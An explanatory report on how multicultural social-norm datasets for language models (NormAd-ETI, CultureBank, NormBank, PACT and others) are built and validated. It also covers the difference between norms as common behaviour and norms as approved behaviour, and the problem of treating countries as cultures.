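# Validating datasets of social norms for language models across cultures

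## How datasets of social norms for several cultures are built

A dataset of social norms is a collection of short written statements about how people in some group behave, or which behaviour they approve or disapprove of. Computer scientists compile these collections for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can use a dataset to train a model or to test it. In a test, a researcher might describe a dinner in some country, ask the model whether a guest behaved acceptably, and compare its answer with the one in the dataset. The first large collections mostly covered American life. In about 2023, researchers began to publish collections that span many countries. One covers 75, more than any research team knows at first hand.

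In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built NormAd-ETI, a dataset of customs for eating, visiting, gift-giving and basic manners. One record, for Egypt, contains a value, a rule of thumb, a situation and a label. The value is respect for the effort a host puts into a meal. The rule of thumb, a one-sentence norm that joins a judgment to an action, is that it is correct to leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance and appreciation. In the situation, Michael eagerly empties his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed his friend Tom's cooking, followed by the question of whether this was acceptable. The label gives the answer, which is No. The situation never mentions Egypt, so a model has to rely on the context the tester adds, which may be the rule, the country alone, or the country together with the value.

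A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour that members of a group share and expect one another to follow. A norm entry is one record in a dataset. It contains a statement about behaviour, the culture it belongs to, and often a situation, a label or an example. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same entry give the same result. Validity is how far the entry is true of the population it names. An entry can be reliable without being valid. For example, every reader may agree that Michael broke the rule about leaving food, even though most people in Egypt clear their plates. Testing validity requires a gold standard, an independent measurement that researchers accept as the reference, such as a survey of table manners in Egypt. "Gold" has a looser meaning in machine-learning papers, where a "gold label", such as the No on Michael's record, is simply the answer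 that a dataset's makers entered as correct.

Few norm datasets can be checked against a gold standard. Their makers mostly rely on review by people who know the culture to support their claims of accuracy. A natural argument for this approach is that an entry needs no further check if it describes behaviour, includes a concrete example and has passed review by an expert editor. How strong this argument is depends first on where the entry came from and on what the reviewers saw when they approved it.

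### Crowd workers and online discussion

Social Chemistry 101 (2020) was one of the earliest large collections. To build it, Forbes and colleagues paid crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) to write rules of thumb about everyday situations, many of them from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. A typical rule is "It's rude to run the blender at 5 AM." In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) class such rules as descriptive, although each contains a judgment. They treat the corpus as a record of American views because 94% of the workers had spent ten years or more in the United States.

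*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) starts from 129 settings, such as a bus or an amusement park. GPT-3, an early large language model, listed the roles people play in each setting and the things they might do there. Crowd workers then supplied the circumstances under which each behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, is unexpected from the dentist and also from a patient who is checking in. The resulting dataset contains 155,423 norms. Country is one of hundreds of possible circumstances, alongside age, noise and time of day, but the workers were all in the United States, so an entry that names another country records what someone in America believes about it. Outside raters checked a sample of the entries, and only about half were judged fully correct by a majority. Ziems and colleagues publish ratings of this kind because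 they consider agreement between annotators a poor measure for such a creative and subjective task.

Researchers can use online discussions to learn from people in other countries without hiring them. CH-Wang and colleagues wanted pairs of norms, one American and one Chinese, for the same situation. They translated the situations in Social Chemistry 101, searched for each on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, and collected answers to 508,681 questions. They kept only the answer with the most votes for each question because they took a norm to be the most widely accepted judgment of an action. They then used a multilingual text model to score how similar in meaning each American situation was to each Zhihu question, and counted pairs scoring above 0.895 as matches. This gave 3,069 matches. In a random sample of 100, about 80 concerned the same situation.

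GPT-3 then turned the Zhihu answers into rules of thumb, picked the Chinese rule most relevant to each American one, and labelled the pair as an entailment (both express a similar attitude), a contradiction, or no relation, with a sentence of explanation. In one contradiction, the American rule is that it is wrong to be a tattle-tale, while the Chinese rule is that there is nothing wrong with reporting a classmate who cheats. Three annotators, each with at least ten years of life in both cultures, reviewed the output together. The model got the relation wrong in 38.1% of cases, so both the label and the explanation needed revision. In another 3.0%, only the explanation needed major revision. About 5% of the norms had no basis in the Zhihu answer.

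The dataset's headline figure of 3,069 is the number of pairs, which are built from 1,173 distinct American rules and 2,273 distinct Chinese ones. Of these pairs, 1,578 (51%) are labelled "no relation", which leaves 1,059 entailments and 432 contradictions for comparing the two countries. The annotators checked the contradictions against their own experience of both societies as well as the text, which gives these labels real support. But they settled disagreements by discussion, so it is unknown how much three such annotators would agree if they worked independently.

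For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a more automatic procedure to TikTok and Reddit. For the TikTok half, they gathered 720,000 English comments under posts with hashtags for culture shock and cultural difference. A small classifier with 79% accuracy picked out the comments about culture. A language model then extracted who does what, where and to whom, with 82% accuracy across the fields. The researchers grouped similar statements, dropped any group with fewer than five statements, and had another model write a summary of each remaining group. The two halves together contain about 23,000 summaries. Each includes the share of the underlying comments that agree with it, which few other norm datasets provide.

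Four annotators reviewed 200 of the summaries and found more than 93% "traceable", meaning that related information exists somewhere on the internet. Shi and colleagues chose this criterion over factual accuracy because personal accounts are hard to fact-check. The reason is fair, but the criterion is weak because it doesn't distinguish facts from popular stereotypes.

### Norms that a model writes

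In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) generated norms with ChatGPT rather than drawing on human source text. They defined ten social factors, including the topic and place of a conversation, its formality, and the speakers' ages and relative power, and combined these into "situational frames". A trained classifier and 30 handwritten rules removed implausible frames, such as a student and a professor chatting about everyday trivia in a police station. For each of the 28,804 remaining frames, ChatGPT wrote norms for one of six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian or Afghan. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each norm was valid in its culture and kept those for which it assigned "yes" a probability of at least 0.85. The final dataset contains 155,929 statements.

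The weak point is the second question to ChatGPT, because if the model has learned something false about Afghan greetings, the error affects both the statement it writes and its later assessment of that statement. Pham and colleagues also had crowd workers who had passed a test of their native knowledge rate a sample of 200 norms per culture, under 1% of the total, on a scale from 1 to 5. Correctness averaged 3.83, ranging from 4.05 for Canadian norms to 3.16 for British ones. The low British score is surprising, given how much English text such models learn from. The paper is inconsistent about the number of raters. Its section on limitations mentions one annotator per culture, while its appendix mentions five workers per norm.

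Pham and colleagues also tested whether their base was useful. After training on it, Llama 3, an open model, got better at judging statements in EtiCor, a separate etiquette corpus. Its F1 score, which combines how many correct answers a model finds with how few false ones it adds, rose from 72.5 to 81.0. This is evidence that the statements in the base resemble what other dataset-makers have written down. It is weaker evidence about the people the statements describe, because two collections can share the same conventional ideas.

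A model can also draft the entries, with people deciding which to keep. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of Iranian norms made this way. Each entry gives an environment, a behaviour, a label of expected, normal or taboo and, where relevant, the kind of person acting. In one entry, an unmarried Muslim woman obtaining her father's consent at a wedding ceremony is labelled expected. Two native speakers of Farsi compared 100 samples from several models and chose Anthropic's Claude, whose norms were the most specific to Iran. Claude produced 2,100 entries. Three native speakers then edited them and removed those that were irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical, which left 1,500. Later additions, mostly to cover cases where the label changes with the person, brought the total to 1,699.

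Saffari and colleagues had asked Claude for labels too, but only to make it write more decisively, and they discarded them. Three annotators who grew up in Iran labelled every entry independently, and each entry took the majority label. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The Iranian dataset is about a hundredth the size of Multi-Cultural Norm Base, largely because people from the country had to judge every entry.

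### From a reference work to test items: NormAd-ETI

NormAd-ETI has the strongest claim to expert editing of any dataset described so far, because it is built from a reference work, the Cultural Atlas. Australian organisations set up this website to inform their public about the customs of other countries. Rao and colleagues report that its makers interview members of the communities concerned and have community experts, religious leaders and academics validate the articles. The experts' work ends there, and others later turn the articles into norm entries.

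Rao and colleagues started with etiquette pages for 75 countries, which list roughly five to ten norms under each topic, such as dining or home visits. They gave these norms to GPT-4 Turbo and asked it to write a value, a rule of thumb and a short story. They asked for nine stories per topic and country: three in which a character follows the norm (labelled Yes), three in which someone breaks it (No), and three in which neither happens (Neutral). The instructions define a rule of thumb as an action "appropriate in the above country's culture, but inappropriate in other cultures". This definition favours norms that distinguish a country from others, so a custom that Egypt shares with most of the world is a poor candidate, however central it may be to Egyptian manners. Saffari and colleagues similarly steered Claude towards Iranian norms that outsiders might find surprising.

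Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, the conference version of the same paper, follow one Indian custom through the process. The Atlas text explains that Indians consider the left hand unclean because people generally use it for washing themselves. From this the model derived a value, respect for personal hygiene and "intercultural boundaries", and a rule, that it is correct to eat with the right hand or with both hands together. In the story, Lisa reaches for a cookie with her left hand. Each step adds something to the visible excerpt of the source text, which doesn't mention eating with both hands or whether a cookie counts as a meal. Allowing both hands also fits oddly with the idea that the left is unclean. These details may come from elsewhere in the article or from the model, but a reader of the finished entry cannot tell which.

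For entries labeled Neutral, Rao and colleagues used norms from a different part of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which sorts countries into eight clusters by their answers to surveys about values. One such entry for Mexico pairs a rule about complimenting food with a story in which Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. The label means that the story neither follows nor breaks the rule, not that Mexicans are indifferent to sharing lunch. By the procedure Rao and colleagues describe, the rule itself comes from outside Mexico's cluster.

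After generation came a series of filters and checks:

| Stage | Entries | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the story fit the rule? Three rounds, with rewriting | all | GPT-4 | 2,726 remain |
| Does the rule follow from the Atlas text? | 2,726 | GPT-4, with a manual look at failures | minus 73 |
| Is the value a general form of the rule? | the rest | GPT-4 | minus 20, leaving 2,633 |
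| Was GPT-4 right in the two preceding checks? | 144 | two graduate students | kappa 1.0 and 0.86 |
| Do the parts fit each other and the Atlas? | 300 | crowd workers in the US, Mexico and India, three per entry | 84.2% approval, kappa 0.56 |
| Can people find the label from story and rule? | 480 | two graduate students | 95.6% correct |
| Can people find it from story, value and country? | 36 | graduate students from India, China and South Korea | 91.6% correct |

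The final 2,633 entries comprise 943 with the label Yes, 875 with No and 815 with Neutral.

The crowd workers who rated the dataset answered five questions. Two were about whether the rule and the value match the Atlas text, and three were about whether the parts of the entry match one another. Rao and colleagues conclude that the ratings confirm the dataset's validity, but the ratings don't show whether people in the country behave as the entry says, which is the kind of validity that matters for a norm entry. Most workers could not have judged this, since they came from three countries and the entries covered 75. The kappa is 0.56, the same as for the Iranian dataset, but the Iranian figure measures agreement among three Iranians about Iran, while this one measures agreement among three readers about whether one text follows from another.

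Even as a test of copying, the result is mixed. GPT-4 found fault with the rule's link to the Atlas in 73 of 2,726 entries, under 3%. But when crowd workers checked a sample of the entries that passed, their majority verdict matched the dataset's in only 86% of cases on that link, and in 76% on the link between value and Atlas. Some of the mismatches will be the workers' own mistakes, and the two graduate students agreed with GPT-4 about the rule's link to the Atlas on every item they saw. Still, the two human checks disagree, and the paper doesn't resolve the conflict. Other datasets give some reason to suspect that the filter was too lenient. People who knew the cultures cut 600 of Claude's 2,100 Iranian drafts and revised two-fifths of GPT-3's Chinese-American pairs. Those drafts came from less constrained tasks and in part from an older model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

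The tests of human performance were meant to give models a target to beat. When people are given the rule, the task is reading comprehension, because anybody who knows that a guest should leave some food can see that Michael did not. The smaller test is more informative because only there could people from a named country contradict an entry about it. Three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 situations for their own country, with the value as a hint but without the rule. Their majority matched the label in 91.6% of cases, but they sometimes disagreed with the dataset. The Korean students accepted a good share of the behaviour that it marks as a violation, matching its label in only 60% of those cases. The test covered only 36 situations, or 1.4% of the dataset, and three of its countries, or 4%, none of them in Africa, Europe or the Americas.

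NormAd-ETI can be trusted to reflect the Cultural Atlas, though its error rate may be low or as high as one entry in seven. Any reason to trust it as a description of Egypt or Mexico comes from the Atlas.

### What later datasets inherit

Researchers rarely build these datasets from scratch. The American half of the Zhihu dataset is Social Chemistry 101, and the Iranian dataset takes its three labels from NormBank. Reusing a format is harmless, but reusing the norms themselves carries over any flaws in them. By 2026, at least four projects had drawn on NormAd-ETI, either directly or through another dataset.

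One of these, *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), had people from the countries concerned judge the material again. It turned norms from NormAd and two other text datasets into pairs of pictures. The researchers chose these sources partly because people had already validated them extensively, but they still recruited 212 annotators from the 16 countries covered and let them label each picture freely. Of 8,456 candidate pairs, 3,272 passed. Many of the others failed because the picture was poor, so the number of failures does not measure how many norms were false.

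*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 725 norms from NormAd and 911 from two other collections to build a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training and so pushes it towards high-scoring answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, extracted the norms, and a team of model "agents" wrote social scenarios that imply each norm without stating it. One agent tries to infer the norm from the scenario. If it infers a different norm, or picks an action that conflicts with the target norm, the system sends the question back for revision, usually to make the cultural cues clearer.

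This loop works well if the norm is true. If the norm is false, the loop treats a sensible objection as a defect in the question and adds hints until the test-taker accepts the norm. Questions that never succeed are dropped, which may remove some false norms by accident. Human judges' ratings of model answers agreed closely with the automatic scorer's, but the scorer uses the norm as its reference, so its accuracy means fidelity to that norm. Training with a reward model that contains such an error teaches the error, whereas in NormAd-ETI it would affect a model's score on one test question.

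In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) used NormAd-ETI and CultureAtlas to build PACT, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a cultural norm or a personal preference should prevail. For example, a guest in India may wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food is hot. CultureAtlas is a collection of statements derived from Wikipedia and is unrelated to the Cultural Atlas. They used a model to screen 10,875 candidate rows from CultureAtlas and removed 6,868 as factual, non-social or unusable. They did not screen NormAd-ETI this way and kept all 2,633 entries, including the 815 neutral ones.

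Those neutral entries did not contain a norm from the named country. Borah and colleagues needed one, so where the label was neutral or unclear they instructed GPT-4o to "infer the likely norm and construct a plausible contrast". For up to 31% of the material from this source, the recorded cultural expectation may therefore be a model's guess, prompted by a rule from another part of the world. Four annotators reviewed 200 PACT scenarios and approved 96% on every criterion. The criteria were whether the preference is plausible, whether it is distinct from the expectation, and whether the scenario is clear. They did not include whether the country really has the expectation. A model then screened the full dataset using similar criteria.

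Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in five countries on 63 scenarios and asked, among other things, what would be socially appropriate. People's answers about their own country could have been used to check those norms, but the researchers chose not to do so. They say the participants were ordinary residents whose answers show a range of opinions rather than a correct answer.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on PACT, using 610 of its norm statements, for 124 countries and regions, as seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expanded each seed into scenes in which someone is about to act, follows the norm or violates it. The resulting 1,290 examples were used to train a model to state the norms that apply in a given scene. Other models then use those norms to guide their answers to users. Quality control consisted of automatic format checks and reviews in which a model checked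 whether each claim was supported by the seed or its source scene. Two human annotators later compared finished answers with the reference norms of a separate benchmark. No one in this process was assigned to check whether the seeds were true.

By this route, a statement about Egyptian hospitality could have begun in an interview for the Cultural Atlas and become an article there. GPT-4 Turbo could then have turned it into a rule and a story, GPT-4o reworded it as an "expectation", and Claude written a set of scenes from it, before it became advice to a traveller. Experts saw the statement at the start, but each later version was checked only against the one before it, so once an error entered, later versions that repeated it would pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that shared cultural assumptions can survive quality control because one family of models both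 wrote and reviewed their scenes.

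## Norms as common behaviour and norms as approved behaviour

The Egyptian entry about leaving food on the plate could mean that most guests in Egypt leave some, or that hosts there think less of a guest who doesn't. A researcher would test the first claim by watching dinners and the second by asking hosts, and the results might differ. Researchers need to know which kind of claim a norm entry makes before they can decide whether it is true.

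### Behaviour, approval and expectation

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) gave psychology its standard terms for the two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. To distinguish them, the researchers studied littering, which Americans widely condemned even though many of them did it.

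In one experiment, 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital garage found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the garage floor or covered it with rubbish. Overall, 11% of drivers dropped the handbill in the clean garage and 41% did so in the littered one. Some drivers had first seen an accomplice walk past and throw a handbill on the ground, which drew attention to the state of the floor. Among these drivers, 6% littered in the clean garage and 54% in the littered one. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both garages, but drivers saw different evidence of what other people did there.

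FORRT's textbook chapter *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering. Cialdini and colleagues had expected a single piece of litter to reduce littering by making people notice how clean a place was. In their study, littering fell from 18% to 10%, but the drop was not statistically significant. In the replication, however, one piece could be enough to encourage littering.

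In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri defines social norms as rules that people follow because they expect enough others to follow them (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to (a normative expectation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates both from a personal normative belief, which is someone's own view of what people ought to do. Such a belief is close to what survey researchers call an attitude.

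Bicchieri imagines a country where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though many people condemn corruption and the law forbids it. A dataset would mislead if it recorded only that people there bribe officials, or only that they think bribery is wrong. She takes the reverse case from an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who felt bound to share food and return favours. They hunted alone to avoid having to share, and repaired leaking roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would conclude that the Ik had no norm of sharing.

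*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) measured behaviour, attitudes and expectations about women working outside the home by surveying about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Saudi Arabia. Only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home, but 82% agreed that women should be allowed to. When offered a reward for correctly guessing how many of the other men agreed, 92% guessed too low. The researchers interpret this as pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others reject it. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely found the same misperception, though questions about the effects on family life gave a different pattern.

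The injunctive norm in such a case is not obvious. If it is what most people approve of, young Saudi men have a norm that lets women work. If it depends on what people expect others to think, the norm is much less permissive. An entry stating that these men disapprove of working wives would misreport their attitudes, but an expert who shared the common misperception could approve it in good faith.

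### How datasets word their entries

CH-Wang and colleagues cite the distinction and write that they study what people do, not what people think they ought to do. One of their examples seems not to fit that aim. On Zhihu, someone asked how to respond politely to a person with a death in the family, and the chosen answer suggested a pat on the shoulder or a reminder to look after their health. In the instructions given to GPT-3, this answer becomes the rule that it is appropriate to pat someone on the back to show sympathy. The answer is advice about manners, and nobody in the exchange reported how often people in China do this.

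Such a rule can be "descriptive" in another sense if it reports a norm without recommending it, even when the norm concerns approval. An anthropologist can describe what a group approves of without sharing the approval, and "many people in China think it appropriate to pat a mourner on the back" is a factual statement about attitudes. Much of the confusion in norm datasets comes from using "descriptive" for both reports of behaviour and reports of approval.

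Labels can also confuse what is common with what is approved. In NormBank, "expected" could mean that people predict a behaviour or that they demand it. In the Iranian dataset, "normal" suggests frequency and "taboo" suggests disapproval, so an annotator who thinks a behaviour is both common and taboo has to choose between the two labels.

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) proposed a taxonomy for such entries in *Cultural Compass*. It records the culture a norm belongs to, the situation it applies in, and whether it governs dealings between people or between a person and an AI system. It also records whether the norm concerns behaviour, belief or language, and whether law or informal pressure upholds it. A sixth dimension, the "mode of articulation", separates commands ("prescriptive") from statements of practice ("descriptive"). Cheng and colleagues infer the mode from the wording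 and allow a norm to have both labels. They illustrate the taxonomy with four norms from NormAd-ETI, and the last column below adds what a researcher would have to find out to test each one.

| Country | Norm, shortened | Label | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | One must always address the eldest in a household politely | descriptive | whether people consider this an obligation |
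| Sudan | Arrive close to the agreed time, out of respect for the host | prescriptive | whether hosts mind early or late guests |
| Chile | Slight lateness is acceptable at social gatherings but not at business meetings | both | whether people mind lateness in each setting |
| Canada | Keeping private matters such as wealth out of conversation unless invited | both | unclear: how often people raise them, or whether others mind |

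Cheng and colleagues explain the descriptive label by saying that the wording indicates how a norm is expressed in the country. But a sentence containing "must" is an odd example of a statement of practice, and counting polite greetings in Singapore would not show that people feel obliged to give them. The label "both" records only how a sentence is phrased. It would be valuable if someone had measured behaviour and approval and found that they matched.

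The problem also affects testing. In their appendix, Cheng and colleagues discuss a version of the Egyptian entry in which leaving a little food "signifies abundance" and shows appreciation. They treat it as describing a behaviour and say that a model would violate it by advising a visitor to finish the plate out of politeness. If the entry only described what guests usually do, that advice would be unusual rather than wrong. A third reading is that the entry describes what leftover food means to a host, which could be true even if few guests leave any.

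Cheng and colleagues then wrote 40 prompts for each norm and had one language model judge whether other models' answers violated it. When the prompt named no country, the violation rate for norms between people was 22% for Gemini 2 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these violations may be advice that departs from common practice without offending anyone. The researchers call for human experts to validate the judge, but the norms would be just as ambiguous to an expert.

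*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to defining norms by behaviour. Its benchmark CCBench-Health tests whether models adapt health advice to users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The norms come from Mosaica, a collection of cultural profiles that experts compiled through months of interviews. The researchers asked Google's Gemini to list the health norms that people in each culture "tend to follow" as patients, and to phrase each as one person's behaviour, starting with "The person". They checked by hand that Gemini had not invented any of the 95 norms.

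"Tend to follow" refers to a population, and the rewriting removes that reference. One Afghan norm is that the person may defer decisions to a male relative, which would be true if a single patient did so. The word "may" appears in 14 of the 15 Burmese norms but only 5 of the 20 Chinese ones, which probably reflects Gemini's wording or that of the profiles more than any measured difference between patients. The lists also mix approved conduct with mere habit. The Afghan norms include keeping halal dietary laws, which have religious authority, and eating a diet high in sugar and low in water, which probably nobody approves of.

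Varadarajan and colleagues then created ten fictional users, called personas, for each culture. They randomly decided whether a persona holds each cultural value, scored it +1 or −1, and averaged the scores of the values behind a norm. The persona follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if the average is zero. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions rests on respect for authority and on politeness. A persona with both values hesitates, one with neither avoids hesitating, and one with a single value is neutral. If personas have an equal and independent chance of holding each value, on average a quarter will follow this norm, a quarter will avoid it and half will be neutral, regardless of how Afghan patients behave.

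This design has the advantage of not assuming that everyone in a country follows its norms. A model has to work out from earlier conversations whether the user follows a norm, so the test still works if the norm is uncommon. For the same reason, the benchmark can't show that a norm is common. Given those conversations, GPT-5.2 adapted to 6.5% of the norms that personas followed and 51.7% of those they avoided. The conversations raised the second figure by only 4.4 percentage points, from 47.3%, because a generic answer usually leaves the norm out anyway.

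### The argument for describing behaviour

The case for descriptive entries is roughly that a sentence about what people do makes a factual claim without endorsing the practice, so reviewers can set aside their own view of it. On this view, someone who knows the country can therefore check the sentence against what they have seen, and once they approve it, it needs no further check.

This argument has some merit, but each of its steps has a weakness. A reviewer who reads "it is wrong to eat with the left hand" may wonder whether to judge the rule itself or how common it is in India. The wording "People in India avoid eating with the left hand" removes that doubt.

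Read as a factual claim, "People in X remove their shoes when they visit someone" gives no frequency. Linguists call sentences like this generics, and no fixed share makes them true. Most people accept that mosquitoes carry malaria, although only a small fraction of mosquitoes do. If a careful study found that 55% of guests in X take off their shoes, "most guests" would be correct, but a traveller who relied on the entry to predict what other guests do would be wrong 45% of the time. At 95%, few people would object to the entry. Behaviour in neighbouring countries matters too. The 55% would be a striking local custom if only 5% of guests next door removed their shoes, but if 95% did, X would stand out for how often guests keep their shoes on.

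Theories of norms don't specify what share of a group must conform for a norm to exist. Bicchieri's definition requires a "sufficiently large" part of the group to conform, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people differ in what they count as sufficient and that some norms tolerate more deviance than others. That is reasonable in a theory of why individuals conform, but it leaves reviewers without a common standard. Two reviewers who both know that 75% of guests comply with a norm could still disagree about the entry, one approving it because most guests comply and the other rejecting it because many don't. Two others could both approve it even though one believes that 55% comply and the other 95%.

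Even a percentage needs to specify what it counts. "75%" could mean that three-quarters of guests always remove their shoes, or that every guest does so on three visits out of four. An entry such as "at least three-quarters of adults in X took off their shoes the last time they visited a friend" is clumsy, but it is specific enough that a reviewer's judgement of it could be right or wrong. CultureBank comes closer to this by reporting the share of comments that agree, though people who comment on TikTok are not a representative sample of a country's population.

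A sentence that describes a common practice does not endorse it, but the way a dataset uses that sentence can. Once a dataset treats the practice as the correct answer, a model earns credit for recommending it, as when Cheng and colleagues count contrary advice as a violation. People also use descriptions to decide what to do. Cialdini and colleagues argue that we take common behaviour as evidence of what is sensible, and the drivers in their study behaved accordingly.

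Leaving out approval can also do harm. A model that told a young Saudi man that few wives work outside the home would be accurate, but it could strengthen his mistaken belief that other men object. In an experiment with 500 men in Riyadh, Bursztyn and colleagues told half of them how many others in their session supported women working. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. The men's behaviour depended partly on a mistake about other men's attitudes, which a dataset entry that records only behaviour would not correct.

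A dataset can also record what people approve of without endorsing it. For example, "Most people in X think that guests should remove their shoes" only reports an attitude. Wanting a dataset to be neutral is therefore a reason to name the people who hold a norm, but not a reason to record behaviour rather than approval.

An informed person who checks an entry may not know how common the behaviour is. Someone who grew up in Egypt has seen many dinners, but mostly in a few families and without keeping count of what guests did. When asked what guests do, they may recall what their parents told them to do. Bicchieri points out that prohibitions are even harder to check because the forbidden behaviour is rarely seen. If nobody on a street stares at passers-by, an observer can't tell whether a rule forbids it or people simply aren't interested without knowing their beliefs and expectations.

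People can also be badly wrong about their own society. Bicchieri cites a study from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) provides much larger evidence, from nationally representative surveys in 60 countries. On average across countries, 91.3% of respondents agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but people underestimated that support by 20.6 percentage points. The average guess was too low in every country. For giving women priority in hiring for leadership positions, people overestimated support in 20 countries and underestimated it in the others. The researchers attribute most of these errors to people overestimating how common minority views are and exaggerating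 the differences between men and women.

These results count against the assumption that living in a country is enough to know its norms, but they don't show that expert reviewers make equally large errors. The respondents were ordinary residents estimating private opinions on contested subjects. Everyday customs, such as leaving shoes at the door, are easier to observe than opinions, so experts may judge them more accurately. In the Saudi research, men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives had only small misperceptions. Experts who interview many people, as those behind Mosaica and the Cultural Atlas do, may have a similar advantage. But some interviewees will describe a custom as it ought to be rather than as people practise it. None of these studies tested whether cultural experts report frequencies or ideals.

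Reviewers could at least judge separately whether a behaviour is common and whether it is approved. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks language models both "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" about the same dilemma. Keeping the answers separate in a dataset would also make model scores easier to interpret. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models predict injunctive norms less well than descriptive ones, a difference that a single score over mixed entries would hide.

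### Checking behaviour against ratings of appropriateness

A survey could replace the expert's memory if it measures the same thing as the entry. Research on everyday norms often measures approval. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) treats these norms as people's judgements of behaviour, and the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), a survey in 90 societies, asks how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation.

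If people in country X rate taking off one's shoes at a friend's door as highly appropriate, 95% of guests might do it, or only 10% if hosts find the gesture considerate but unnecessary. Asking people to rate keeping shoes on would be more informative, because if they consider that inappropriate, taking them off is close to a duty. Even then, the survey would not show how many guests comply. People might strongly disapprove of shoes indoors while only 55% of guests take them off, just as people can condemn bribery where it is common. Ratings of appropriateness therefore can't confirm or refute a dataset entry about how people commonly behave.

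Ratings still provide indirect evidence of behaviour, since approval and behaviour often go together. To use them this way, a researcher would need to know how closely the two match for that kind of norm. The match may be close for greetings, which take little effort and happen in public, and loose for paying taxes.

Alternatively, the researcher could reword the entry as "people in X think that guests should take off their shoes" and compare that with the ratings. This would fairly test the new sentence but not the original claim about behaviour. To test that claim, the researcher would have to observe visits or ask a sample of people what they did the last time they were guests.

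## Which people a norm entry describes

A norm entry about "people in X" doesn't specify whom a researcher should survey to test it. "People in India eat with the right hand" could be true of most adults in one state but not another, or of grandparents but not students. Until the entry names a population, nobody can say which survey result would refute it.

Most entries involve two populations. One is the people who hold the norm, such as the Egyptian hosts who appreciate some leftover food. The other is the people whose behaviour it governs, who might be all guests or only Egyptian ones, since a host may forgive a foreigner who doesn't know the custom. The record about Michael's empty plate gives only a country, so it specifies neither population.

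### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

Most norm datasets sort their entries by country, but papers on culture and language software more often use language as their main proxy for culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of these papers, found that 72.8% use language and 22.2% use a country or region.

Describing norms by country has practical advantages. A list of countries can cover the world without anyone having to decide where one culture ends and the next begins. Large surveys usually sample by country, so researchers can compare a dataset with them. Users also tend to think in terms of countries, as when a traveller asks about manners in Egypt rather than among young professionals in Cairo. The people of a country share laws, schools and broadcasters, which gives them some habits in common.

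Coverage is uneven across places. Among the 50 papers in *CultureMINE* that compare up to ten places, around half include the United States and India, while 70 of the 79 places appear five times or fewer.

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, measured how much norms labelled "India" can differ between regions of the country. They divided India into five regions and recruited five people from each who had lived there for most of their lives. All 25 answered the same 611 open questions about everyday life, such as what people most often give to new parents. When at least four of the five people in a region gave equivalent answers, the researchers recorded that answer as the region's. All five regions had a recorded answer to 132 questions, and all five answers matched on only 52 of those (39.4%). Regions agreed most often about traffic and least often about festivals.

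Five people are a tiny sample for a region with more inhabitants than most countries, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. If Indians everywhere split evenly between two answers to every question, at least four of the five people in any one region would agree 37.5% of the time, and this would happen in all five regions for only about 5 of the 611 questions. The regions actually gave differing answers to 80 questions.

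A bigger concern is how the researchers counted differences. They treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about festive fabrics. They also listed jewellery as the northern gift for new parents and bangles as the southern one, although bangles are jewellery. The share of customs common to all five regions is therefore probably higher than 39.4%. Other differences are harder to explain this way. For example, respondents in the east associated shop discounts with the festival of Durga Puja, while those in the north associated them with Diwali.

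Madhusudan and colleagues also gave eight language models a choice between the regional answers without naming a region. The models chose answers from central and northern India 30–40% more often than expected. A model that drafts an "Indian" norm may therefore write a northern one, and a reviewer from Delhi would see nothing wrong with it.

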